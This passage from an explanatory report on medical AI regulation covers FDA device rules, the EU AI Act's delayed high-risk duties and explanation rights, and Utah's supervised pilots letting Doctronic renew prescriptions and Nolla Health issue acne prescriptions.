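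Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, even if it explains the basis for them. AMIE presented possible diagnoses to the patients in Boston, so a commercial product that did the same would be a device. The FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements for some devices, and Covington notes that the revised guidance still focuses on tools for professionals.

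### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems even if they are easy to check. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that most AI medical devices fall into this category because European device law requires an outside body to assess them. Some low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves can fall outside the category.

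The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems on the Act's own list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output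 and stop the system.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency patient triage, so a patient could ask a hospital why its system gave her a low priority. The right does not cover a diagnostic system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

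These duties could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing describes a European Commission proposal to regulate medical AI mainly through device law, with a limited role for the AI Act. Devices on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Developers often replace their language models, so they may find it hard to rely on this exception.

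Neither set of rules requires a particular form of explanation. The table gives a reading of how far each form would help a developer meet them, and regulators have not ruled on these cases:

| Explanation | FDA: can the doctor review the basis? | EU: can people interpret and oversee the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph path | Largely, if the graph computes the diagnosis. Only in part if a language model makes the final choice | Helps a doctor find a wrong medical claim and override the result |
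| Citation | In part, if she can open the full source and see how it fits the patient | Helps her check a claim, but may increase automation bias |
| Chain of thought | Poorly by itself, because it may omit what influenced the answer | Easy to read, but the maker would need evidence that it is a reliable guide |

None of the three would be enough under either set of rules, because a developer must also describe the system's accuracy and limitations. A hospital answering an Article 86 request could use a path or a citation to set out the main elements of a triage decision, but it would also have to explain the software's role and what its staff decided.

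### Supervision in Utah

Utah is testing whether regulators can build trust in a system by supervising it closely at first and then less. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax specific rules for one company for a limited period if the agency that regulates the field consents. In January 2026 the office allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* permits the system to renew a medicine that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for up to 90 days. The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

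Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a system renews prescriptions. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. In each group of medicines, physicians review the first 250 requests before the system sends the prescriptions to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system brings in a clinician only when its own rules require it.

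In spring 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five people overseeing it were all AI specialists and none was a doctor. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

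About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. Later figures from the public radio station KUER, cited by Nonalgorithmic, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. Doctronic says its system agreed with human doctors 97 per cent of the time. The state has recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check the results. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. These 13 cases don't give an error rate without the total number of renewals reviewed.

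An agreement rate also means less when reviewers don't judge independently. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians sometimes abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong one that appeared to have a good source. A reviewer who sees the AI's decision first may approve it for the same reason. The state would learn more if reviewers made their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

Reviewers can also miss a problem if they have only the information the system has. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic summarises a criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctor's notes. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". An explanation would not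 solve this unless it also listed the missing information for the patient or reviewer, as the FDA recommends for decision-support software.

Utah went further in October 2026, when it allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

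The short list provides some of the protection that people hope to get from explanations. A physician can judge whether a cream suits a patient without knowing how the software chose it, and the wrong cream is likely to do less harm than a missed appendicitis. The same stages would protect patients much less if the system diagnosed any complaint. Even if reviewers found no dangerous decisions among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the hundred conversations in Boston. That limit assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous decision and that later patients resemble the first 500.

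The two Utah pilots also differ in the legal recourse patients have when supervision fails. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. But critics cited by Nonalgorithmic say its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. For the acne pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla therefore could not use its terms to limit a patient's claim over a bad reaction to a cream, even if the patient could not show how the AI chose it.
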